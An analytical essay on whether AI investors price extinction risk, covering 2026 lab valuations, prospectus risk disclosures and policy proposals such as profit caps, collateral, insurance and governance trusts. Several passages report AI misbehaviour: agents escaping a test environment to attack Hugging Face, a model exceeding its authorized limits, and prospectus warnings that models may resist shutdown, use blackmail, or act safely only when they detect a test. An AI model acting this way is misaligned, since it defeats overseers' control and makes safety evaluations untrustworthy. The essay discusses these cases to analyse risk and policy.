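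Andreessen's argument addresses only the worry that an AI system will want something. Without wanting anything, a system could still cause a disaster while carrying out a badly specified task or following a malicious person's orders. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 and attacked the software platform Hugging Face were trying to do well in an evaluation. The attack came nowhere near causing human extinction, but it casts doubt on Andreessen's claim that people will remain in control of what they build. His firm has not visibly changed its position. According to Axios, it signed a public letter that summer supporting models whose parameters anyone can download, which OpenAI and Anthropic had argued could be dangerous.

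Vinod Khosla, whose firm put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, takes the danger more seriously. In his 2024 essay "AI: Dystopia or Utopia?" he accepted that AI carries real risks but thought that losing the technological race to China would be more dangerous for the West. In November 2023 he had written in The Information that the directors who dismissed Altman could have set back AI's benefits to the world.

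Khosla compares the risk of acting with the risk of refusing, which is sounder than declaring one of them zero, but he still needs to put numbers on the comparison. People could survive China leading in AI and perhaps recover from it, so the rivalry can outweigh an extinction risk only if that risk is very small, or if a Chinese laboratory would take an equally large risk should others hold back. The second condition is Tan's argument about rival states, which holds only if the rival is nearly certain to go ahead.

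According to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026), Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI, which is seeking investors' money, would not go public that year, citing safety, and that even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade would be "unacceptable". That figure describes the whole field, so it can't be used directly in the break-even formula for one deal. But it is more than double the 4.2% risk at which the hypothetical venture partner in the earlier example would refuse to invest once she counted her own life.

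Investors who spoke publicly about Anthropic in 2026 mostly discussed its business. Alfred Lin of Sequoia said in MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* that startups and large companies were using Claude, Anthropic's model, for complex work. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter told a conference three days before the listing that the offering was one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. People rarely mention extinction when promoting a share sale, so these remarks are weak evidence of what either man believes about the risk.

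### What the share-offering documents disclose

Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26, 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's prospectus says advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

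Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that models might resist being shut down, or use blackmail to keep running. As AI does more of the work of building new models, those models could inherit flaws that are hard to find, or arrive faster than the company can test them. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which limits what the tests can prove. Anthropic admits that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and that rivals may not take similar precautions, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

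David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, says Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that its capability could outpace safety (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Thezvi, who expects AI to be very dangerous, thinks the same prospectus understates the danger. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. In his reading, Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Investors who want a laboratory to slow down alone could learn from the prospectus that Anthropic doesn't plan to.

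The filing mostly describes disasters in terms of the lawsuits, new regulation and reputational damage they would bring the company. This makes little sense for extinction, which would leave no courts or regulators. The framing comes partly from securities law, which requires companies to disclose risks to the investment. The law also gives companies a reason to list every risk they can think of, because a warning in the prospectus helps protect them if shareholders sue later. The length of the section is therefore poor evidence of how worried Anthropic is.

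According to the filing, a serious incident at any laboratory could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt Anthropic too. Sequoia's stakes in four laboratories spread the risk that one falls behind, but an accident at any one of them would hurt all four.

SpaceX's prospectus drew attention for different warnings. CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* says the company could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. CNA's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* reports its warning that data centres in orbit depend on untested technology. Moneywise tallied all 38 pages of risks and found that two themes dominated, one of them Musk. None of these accounts mentions a threat to humanity, but they are selective, and the prospectus may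 include such a warning. SpaceX was also telling investors that AI made up $26.5 trillion of its $28.5 trillion potential market, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

OpenAI has filed a prospectus confidentially, so its risk factors are not yet public. OpenAI must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Safe Superintelligence has not announced a share offering.

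### Prices before and after the pauses of 2026

If investors priced danger, they had plenty of evidence to use in the second half of 2026. The valuations come from SmartAsset, Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The rest of the information comes from press reports and the laboratories' announcements.

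| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI completes a round at $852 billion |
| May | Anthropic completes a round at $965 billion |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during an evaluation |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, and Anthropic pauses some higher-risk training for several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models and shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
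| Late September | OpenAI reportedly seeks at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion |
| Early October | Prospective buyers value Anthropic at up to $2 trillion |
| Late October | After a briefing on Anthropic's finances, they lower this to $1.4-1.5 trillion |
| Early November | OpenAI secures about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion |
| After November 5 | The Nasdaq 100 index falls 6.4% in a day, and estimates for Anthropic drop to $1.2-1.3 trillion |
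| November 18 | Anthropic sells shares at a price that values it at about $1.5 trillion |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. Within two months, investors had valued both OpenAI and Anthropic about 50% higher than in the spring. Anthropic priced its shares above its planned range, and they closed 17% higher on their first day.

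The order of events can't establish that investors were indifferent to danger, although it looks that way. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September and told investors that growth had sped up since. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. Without the pauses, the valuations might have risen further. OpenAI did raise less than it had sought, at a lower price, but technology shares were falling at the time. The Nasdaq lost more than 11% between early October and the listing, and Nvidia's chief executive resigned the week before it. The cuts to Anthropic's valuation were reportedly due to its accounts and the falling market.

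A pause can also raise or lower a laboratory's value. It delays revenue and may signal that regulators will step in. But a model too dangerous to release is probably also very capable, and an investor might reasonably pay more for a company that can build it. If the pause prevents an accident, it also protects the value of the shares. The price alone shows only the net effect.

Thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Suppose investors' estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 1% to 10%. The average payoff from an Anthropic share would fall by about 9%, but so would the payoff from every bond, house and bank deposit. An alarmed investor would have little reason to sell because there would be nothing safer to buy. Even a 9% fall would be hard to notice in a stock that opened 34% above its offer price and lost half of that gain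 by the evening.

Someone who expected the world to end would have less reason to save, so interest rates might be a better measure of that expectation than share prices. Bond yields rose that autumn, but companies were borrowing enormous sums to build data centres, which could easily explain the rise.

The worries investors voiced at the time were about money and politics. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* mentions market volatility, tighter regulation under a Democratic Congress and growing public hostility to AI. The danger of AI probably affects share prices mainly through the threat of regulation. A frightening incident makes regulation more likely, and regulation costs shareholders money but, unlike extinction, leaves them alive to bear the loss.

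Altman's decision to keep OpenAI private in 2026 is the clearest case of a laboratory giving up something investors wanted and citing safety. But in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had already said that a listing might be a while away because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

### Other reasons to invest

Revenue explains much of the rise in valuations. Anthropic's sales grew by 1,300% to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and it took in another $17 billion in the third quarter. Its $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, which makes its $1.25 trillion valuation 25 times revenue. The two multiples are close, although Anthropic has presented itself from the start as the more careful company. Any premium for safety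 or discount for danger is too small to see in this comparison.

Revenue does not fully explain what investors pay for AI companies. SpaceX listed at about 94 times its 2025 revenue, with an AI business that was losing billions, and Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion with no product on sale. Those prices, like venture prices, depend on hopes of enormous success. Growing revenue is also compatible with the portfolio account. Investors will pay more for a laboratory whose revenue is growing, and the danger doesn't put them off because their losses are capped.

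Much of the money from technology companies is tied to supply deals, which can repay an investor even if the shares do badly. All seven buyers in Anthropic's $26 billion private placement supply chips, memory or computing capacity: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, 34 times what the seven paid for their shares, and nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure.

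Similarly, Anthropic still had $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised by the end of June, because its customers were paying for much of its spending. Investors' money has so far mainly helped Anthropic convince suppliers that it can honour very long contracts. An investor who declined to buy shares would therefore not have deprived the company of money it was about to spend, but might have made those contracts harder to sign.

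Some of the money goes to a direct competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI division, xAI, up to $120.5 billion for computing power through 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, a year of payments would be twice what SpaceX earned from all its businesses in 2025. xAI can't train its own models on the chips Anthropic is renting, but it can use the income to buy more. If an investor chose Anthropic because she thought it was the more careful laboratory, and she is right, she is also helping to finance a less careful one.

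National rivalry is harder to assess. Khosla gives it as a reason, and Mint reported in June that OpenAI was discussing a government stake with the Trump administration. Governments including those of Singapore and Abu Dhabi have bought stakes in the laboratories through their sovereign funds. These investments could be strategic, but the same funds buy airports and office buildings. Most private investors in these rounds have given commercial reasons.

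Sincere disbelief is the hardest explanation to distinguish from the portfolio account. An investor who thinks extinction is impossible and one who thinks it likely but leaves it out of the investment calculation would both buy shares in several laboratories, pay for revenue and ignore safety terms. A researcher could tell them apart by asking investors to estimate the risk before they buy, then checking whether those with higher estimates invest less or ask for more in return. Tallinn and Hogarth gave their views of the risk publicly and invested anyway. The partners of most other funds have not said how likely they think extinction is.

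## Judging proposals to make investors count the catastrophe

A rule or contract that makes dangerous projects less profitable can change what investors do, whether or not they believe in the danger. Such a proposal has to pass three tests. It must change what someone gains or loses before the catastrophe, because extinction would leave nobody to pay a fine or collect a reward. It must reach the people who decide whether a project goes ahead, such as a fund's general partner, a founder or a company's board. And rival investors must not be able to avoid it, or the project will go ahead with their money. Each proposal also has drawbacks, usually that some useful companies never get funded or that money moves to less careful developers.

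### OpenAI's cap on returns

In 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take outside investment and capped its investors' gains. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above this would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors also had to accept that OpenAI's mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The first backers included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. Microsoft was not part of that round, according to Fortune (2019). Khosla's $50 million could have grown to $5 billion before the cap applied.

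In the fund with 20 companies, a winner returns 60 times the stake, so a cap of 100 times would change nothing. A cap of 20 times would cut a winner's payoff from $300 million to $100 million. The fund averages one winner, so it would expect to collect only the $100 million it invested, and the limited partners would have no reason to join. The general partner, which shares in profits but not in losses, would still expect about $7 million in carried interest.

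Caps between these two levels would change which companies the fund prefers. The table shows the average return per dollar for the safer company, the risky company and the riskier plan from the earlier examples.

| Cap on returns | Safer company (50% chance of 4 times) | Risky company (5% chance of 60 times) | Riskier plan (4% chance of 90 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
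| 75 times | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 40 times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 20 times | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If the cap is below 75 times, the fund no longer wants the founder to switch to the riskier plan. If it is below 40 times, the fund would rather back the safer company. A cap can therefore discourage gambling without ending investment, but it treats a company that might cure a disease the same as one that might kill everyone. It also leaves an investor's losses in a catastrophe unchanged and only reduces the profit she weighs against them. If a cap halved the expected profit of the owner with $2 trillion, that owner's break-even extinction risk would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%.

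OpenAI's profit cap changed several times. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the figure was in single digits. The press reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. At that rate, a cap of 5 times the investment would reach about 31 times after ten years.

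In a letter OpenAI (2025) published in May, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong companies. He expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. He also told Fortune (2025) that more capital would make it easier to buy other companies. By then, investors in the October 2024 round had won the right to ask for their money back if the cap stayed.

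OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. All its shareholders now own ordinary stock with no cap on returns, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make the company worth over $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. The public would then get a larger part of an enormous success, but the foundation, which appoints OpenAI's directors, now has a financial reason to want the company to grow that much.

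The cap took effect before any catastrophe and applied to the people putting up the money, but investors who disliked it could buy shares in a laboratory without one. A law capping returns at every laboratory would prevent this within one country. But it would also make raising money harder for new laboratories, including careful ones, and developers abroad could offer investors better terms.

### Penalties that nobody would live to pay

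Making a company pay for the harm it does works only if the company has enough money. A company that can lose no more than it owns has too little reason to prevent harm larger than that. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a laboratory owns $1 billion and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs the public $100 billion. A $50 million safety programme would remove the risk. On average, the programme would save the public $1 billion but the laboratory only $10 million, so the laboratory won't pay for it.

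A fine due after an extinction would deter nobody, however large, because no court would be left to collect it. Limited liability usually protects a company's investors even when people survive to sue.

One way around this is to charge extra for accidents that people survive. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested damages of (M + H) × F^N for harm caused by AI. H is the harm done, M and F would be set by law, and N is how many of eight warning signs, including self-improvement and intentional deception, contributed. If M is $1 million, H is $9 million, F is 2 and four signs are present, the company owes $160 million. This gives companies a reason to prevent small failures that resemble a larger one, but it doesn't help if the first serious failure causes human extinction.

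Tan proposes that, before deploying an AGI, a developer hand collateral to an independent custodian or put it into a catastrophe bond. The developer would get the money back once the system had proved safe, but would lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed.

In Tan's race between two states, the cost of a catastrophe, D, cancels out because both bear it. Only the leader posts the collateral, C, so C does not cancel. If the winner takes everything, racing begins when the prize exceeds

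[I + (1-π)C]/π

Suppose again that deployment costs 1, the AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and a catastrophe costs each state 100.

| Collateral (C) | Racing begins when the prize exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 23.3 |

Someone who cared equally about both states would deploy only above 23.3, so the collateral has to be 200, or 2D, to make the leader wait that long. If deploying would leave the leader worse off even without the collateral, collateral of D is enough to stop it from racing.

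Tan's equation and description don't quite match. In the equation, the developer loses the collateral only if the AGI is unsafe, a 10% chance here, while in the description, the developer loses it whenever it deploys without a certificate. If deploying without a certificate always meant losing the collateral, 2(1-π)D, or 20, would be enough to deter an uncertified developer from deploying.

Tan admits that no company or state could afford 2D when D is the cost of global ruin. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each gives a loss of $80,000 trillion, more than 50,000 times what Anthropic was worth at its listing. But partial collateral still makes racing less attractive, and for a survivable disaster the full amount may be affordable. If an accident would cost each side $50 billion, the developer would have to post $100 billion. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its November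 share sales, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. (Early figures put the total at about $105 billion, probably because they left out extra shares that the banks could buy.)

Collateral of this size would be expensive. thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at about 8.5%, so borrowing $100 billion at that rate would cost $8.5 billion a year, less whatever the collateral earned. Smaller laboratories might be unable to raise the money, which would leave only the richest developers, who are not necessarily the most careful.

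Tan argues that collateral can also reduce the risk of extinction, because the same flaws could cause either a survivable failure or extinction, and a developer can't tell in advance which. This is plausible if the certifier's tests catch those flaws. But if a dangerous model behaves safely whenever it detects a test, the developer gets the certificate and recovers its collateral.

Investors would bear the cost immediately, since the collateral would come out of money they had provided. Rivals' ability to avoid the requirement would depend on how many governments imposed it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, want liability rules that stop reckless companies from outcompeting careful ones, and a rule covering only some developers would not do this. Tan also warns that a state that expects to lose everything by coming second might accept losing the collateral in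 order to win.

### Insurers and their fear of losing everywhere at once

An insurer collects a fixed premium, so it has no enormous gains to offset its losses. Suppose it covers 20 laboratories, each with a 5% chance of a $100 million claim, and has $420 million to pay them. If the accidents are independent, there is a 0.3% chance that five or more happen and bankrupt the insurer. If all 20 laboratories build on the same model and fail together, expected claims are still $100 million, but there is a 5% chance that they reach $2 billion and bankrupt it. Making the companies in the venture fund succeed or fail together raised the general partner's expected pay, but the same correlation makes the insurer more likely to go bankrupt, so it has good reason to find out whether its customers share a weakness.

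Compulsory insurance also reduces the judgment-proof problem, because developers pay the premium before any accident. The laboratory with $1 billion might have to buy $100 billion of cover. At a 1% risk, an insurer would have to charge it at least $1 billion a year, and the $50 million safety programme would pay for itself if it lowered the premium enough. A developer that thought the risk was imaginary would also have to pay, which matters because the developers that raise the most money and move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger.

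Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough inspecting, advising and safety research to outweigh this. He thinks they do the most good where the risk is a rare disaster that would hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies whose products hurt them. Insurers have sometimes failed to make companies safer, for example by charging too little to win business, or by encouraging the companies they insure to tick boxes and hide information.

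Trout recommends requiring frontier laboratories to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes. One specialized insurer would provide it, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. A laboratory could not insure itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not pay for the research.

The model for this is nuclear power, which Trout (2024) describes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Only reactor operators are liable for an accident, even if they weren't careless. Their liability is capped, and they must carry insurance. Insurers pool their money through American Nuclear Insurers, whose engineers inspect the plants. A mutual owned by the utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects their plants. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took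 them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of its chief executive and chief operating officer.

Trout suggests that raising an AI developer's liability far above about $200 billion would lead the developer to do less work rather than take more care. For a technology that might end human life, doing less work could be safer. But a limit on liability keeps premiums affordable, and without one insurers might refuse to offer cover.

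An insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, and nobody would file a claim after extinction. The insurer would therefore pay for measures that prevent $100 billion accidents, but those measures would not necessarily reduce the risk of extinction. Trout accepts that some risks are uninsurable and would leave them to governments. Another weakness of the nuclear comparison is that a laboratory may be able to avoid the premium by training its next model in another country, whereas a power company can't move its reactor abroad.

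### Sharing the prize

Another way to slow a race is to make losing it less costly. In Tan's model, if the follower receives a share S of the prize, racing begins when the prize exceeds I/[(1-2S)π]. Setting this equal to [I + 2(1-π)D]/π, the threshold that counts both states' losses, gives the share needed:

S* = (1-π)D/[I + 2(1-π)D]

With deployment costing 1, a 90% chance of safety and a catastrophe costing each state 100, this is 10/21, or about 0.48.

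| Follower's share of the prize | Racing begins when the prize exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 2.2 |
| 45% | 11.1 |
| 47.6% | 23.3 |
| 49% | 55.6 |
| 50% | Never |

Most of the effect comes in the last few percentage points, which makes the right share hard to choose. Anything much below 48% leaves most of the problem in place, and at 50% nobody would pay to deploy even a safe and very useful system. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because the harm from a delay is finite. That is a good argument if AGI is dangerous, but if it turned out to be safe, people would lose years of medicines and other benefits.

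Combining the two approaches makes each easier to achieve. With collateral of 50, the follower's share could fall from 48% to 36% and racing would still begin only at 23.3.

Tan gives the windfall clause as an example of prize-sharing. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinary profits for the common good. But giving money to the public slows a race less than giving it to the rival, because the loser still gets nothing. If the leader shared with the public instead of the rival, it would have to give away about 95% of the prize to raise the threshold to 23.3.

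The laboratories' promises are far smaller. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, and Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). In Tan's model, giving the public 26% would raise the threshold for racing only from 1.1 to 1.5, and giving 5% would hardly change the threshold. These gifts may still do a lot of good. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, says the foundation will begin by committing $25 billion to health and to reducing the risks of AI.

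Bostrom has proposed open global investment, under which people and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies developing AGI. In Tan's model, if investors in a rival country owned 20% of the leading company, racing would begin at 1.9 instead of 1.1. Two countries that each owned much of the other's laboratories would have less reason to race, like an investor with equal stakes in both.

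Critics object that the plan would reward founders and early investors whose work had made extinction more likely. Governments could tax the largest gains, but a tax near 100% would make the shares hardly worth owning. The plan could also speed up development if it gave laboratories new money. Buying existing shares from other investors would avoid most of this effect.

A promise to share the prize is also hard to enforce. If AGI gave one state overwhelming military power, that state could cancel a rival's shares or ignore a treaty. Investors in the losing country would bear that risk, and their government might race despite the shares.

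### Attaching safety conditions to the money

Investors made OpenAI's funding depend on a corporate reorganization, and they could make it depend on safety tests in the same way. For example, they could promise $10 billion, pay half immediately and pay the rest only after outside evaluators had tested the new model. Zinner describes a large arrangement of this kind, in which Google had agreed to provide Anthropic with another $20 billion subject to conditions. About $10 billion of that remained available after Google bought shares in November. Those conditions may not concern safety, but the mechanism would be the same.

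Such a condition takes effect early and applies directly to the founder. Its value to an investor depends on how much else she owns. If it cut the added extinction risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, the owner with $2 trillion of other assets would gain $1 billion on average, and the investor with $10 billion would gain $5 million. The larger owner might accept a noticeably lower profit in return, but the smaller one would not.

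Investors' conditions have the most influence when a laboratory urgently needs money and has few other backers. Anthropic is no longer in that position. Its shares now trade on the stock market, and when one investor sells them to another, the company's funds don't change. A new laboratory, or one that spends its cash quickly, would find such conditions harder to refuse.

A badly designed condition could also make things worse. A laboratory might train its model to pass the test without making it safer. A laboratory that failed the test might dismiss its safety staff to save money, or rush out a product to replace the missing funds.

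Investors might also respond to a condition by moving the project to another developer. Suppose the condition would cut a careful laboratory's extinction risk from 0.5% to 0.3%, but the other developer's risk is 1%. If the chance of a move is above about 29%, the condition makes extinction more likely.

### What limited partners could require

Pension funds and endowments could set conditions for the general partners who invest their money. Alex Friedman, a co-founder of the data company Novata, proposes a version of this, which he calls a capital compact, in the Irish Examiner's *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*. Sovereign wealth funds, public pensions and endowments would agree on standards for overseeing AI and give money only to managers and companies that met them. Managers would report their exposure to dangerous technologies to the institutions whose money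 they invest. Each institution would combine these reports and send the results to a neutral nonprofit, which would publish benchmarks. Companies in high-risk fields would undergo independent safety audits.

Friedman estimates that these institutions manage more than $75 trillion. He argues that they are universal owners, so a catastrophe anywhere threatens everything they own. A general partner who needed their money for the next fund would feel pressure from them long before any disaster. Standard reports would also help a pension fund see whether several of its managers had invested in the same laboratory.

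Friedman's precedents are mixed. The Sullivan Principles of 1977 used pressure from investors to improve how American companies treated workers in South Africa under apartheid, but Leon Sullivan gave up on them ten years later and called for companies to leave the country. Friedman also points to a nonprofit that American insurers set up in 1971 to pool their claims records, but no comparable records exist for human extinction.

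Friedman says the compact carries no antitrust risk because it resembles this sharing of data. This argument is more convincing for the reports than for a joint refusal to fund companies that fail the standards.

The compact would also reach only part of the money. Private funds with known stakes in Anthropic supplied about 15% of what it had raised by June 2026. If limited partners providing 30% of those funds' money had joined, they would have influenced less than 5% of Anthropic's capital. Technology companies and public shareholders could easily have replaced that amount.

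Limited partners matter more to a laboratory when it is new and venture funds may be its only backers, as they were at Safe Superintelligence. Even then, a popular general partner could turn away a pension fund that set conditions and take money from a less demanding one. Managers might also avoid audits by refusing to fund any unusual research, including work on vaccines or AI safety.

### Boards that investors cannot control

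A company can also give important decisions to people who don't profit from them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known attempt. It holds a single share that lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, but the share pays nothing and they cannot sell it. For a trustee with no shares of her own, the profit from a dangerous release is zero in the break-even calculation, so she should refuse any added risk of extinction unless she believes the release would benefit the public or keep a worse rival from leading.

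The trust has less control than its majority suggests. It elects three of the seven directors directly, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. It also nominates a fourth, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors. Thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers it a good governance body, but not one focused on AI safety.

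KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both may be capable directors, but they would rely heavily on what Anthropic's own researchers told them when making a decision about an unreleased model.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by ABC News, shows the difference this can make with the sale of Twitter. Its directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer, even if they thought he would run the company badly, while a public benefit corporation's board would have more room to refuse. But such a board also has wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit, so if it wanted to race, it could say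 that racing served humanity.

OpenAI's arrangement looks formally stronger because its foundation appoints the company's whole board, but the two boards share most of their members, including Altman. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who said that nonprofit control had already failed and that OpenAI had neglected safety more than Microsoft or Google. Altman's reinstatement in 2023 showed that a board's legal powers may have little effect if staff and investors are ready to leave.

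Anthropic has raised money despite limiting its investors' control, so such limits seem to do little harm to a successful laboratory. The company does warn shareholders that its mission may lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities. Shareholders would also find it hard to remove managers who were merely incompetent. A laboratory with weaker prospects might not find investors willing to accept such terms.

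The trust can restrain only Anthropic. If its directors refused to release a dangerous model, investors could buy shares in a competitor the same day. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wonders whether competition from less restricted Chinese models will lead American labs to reconsider their safeguards.
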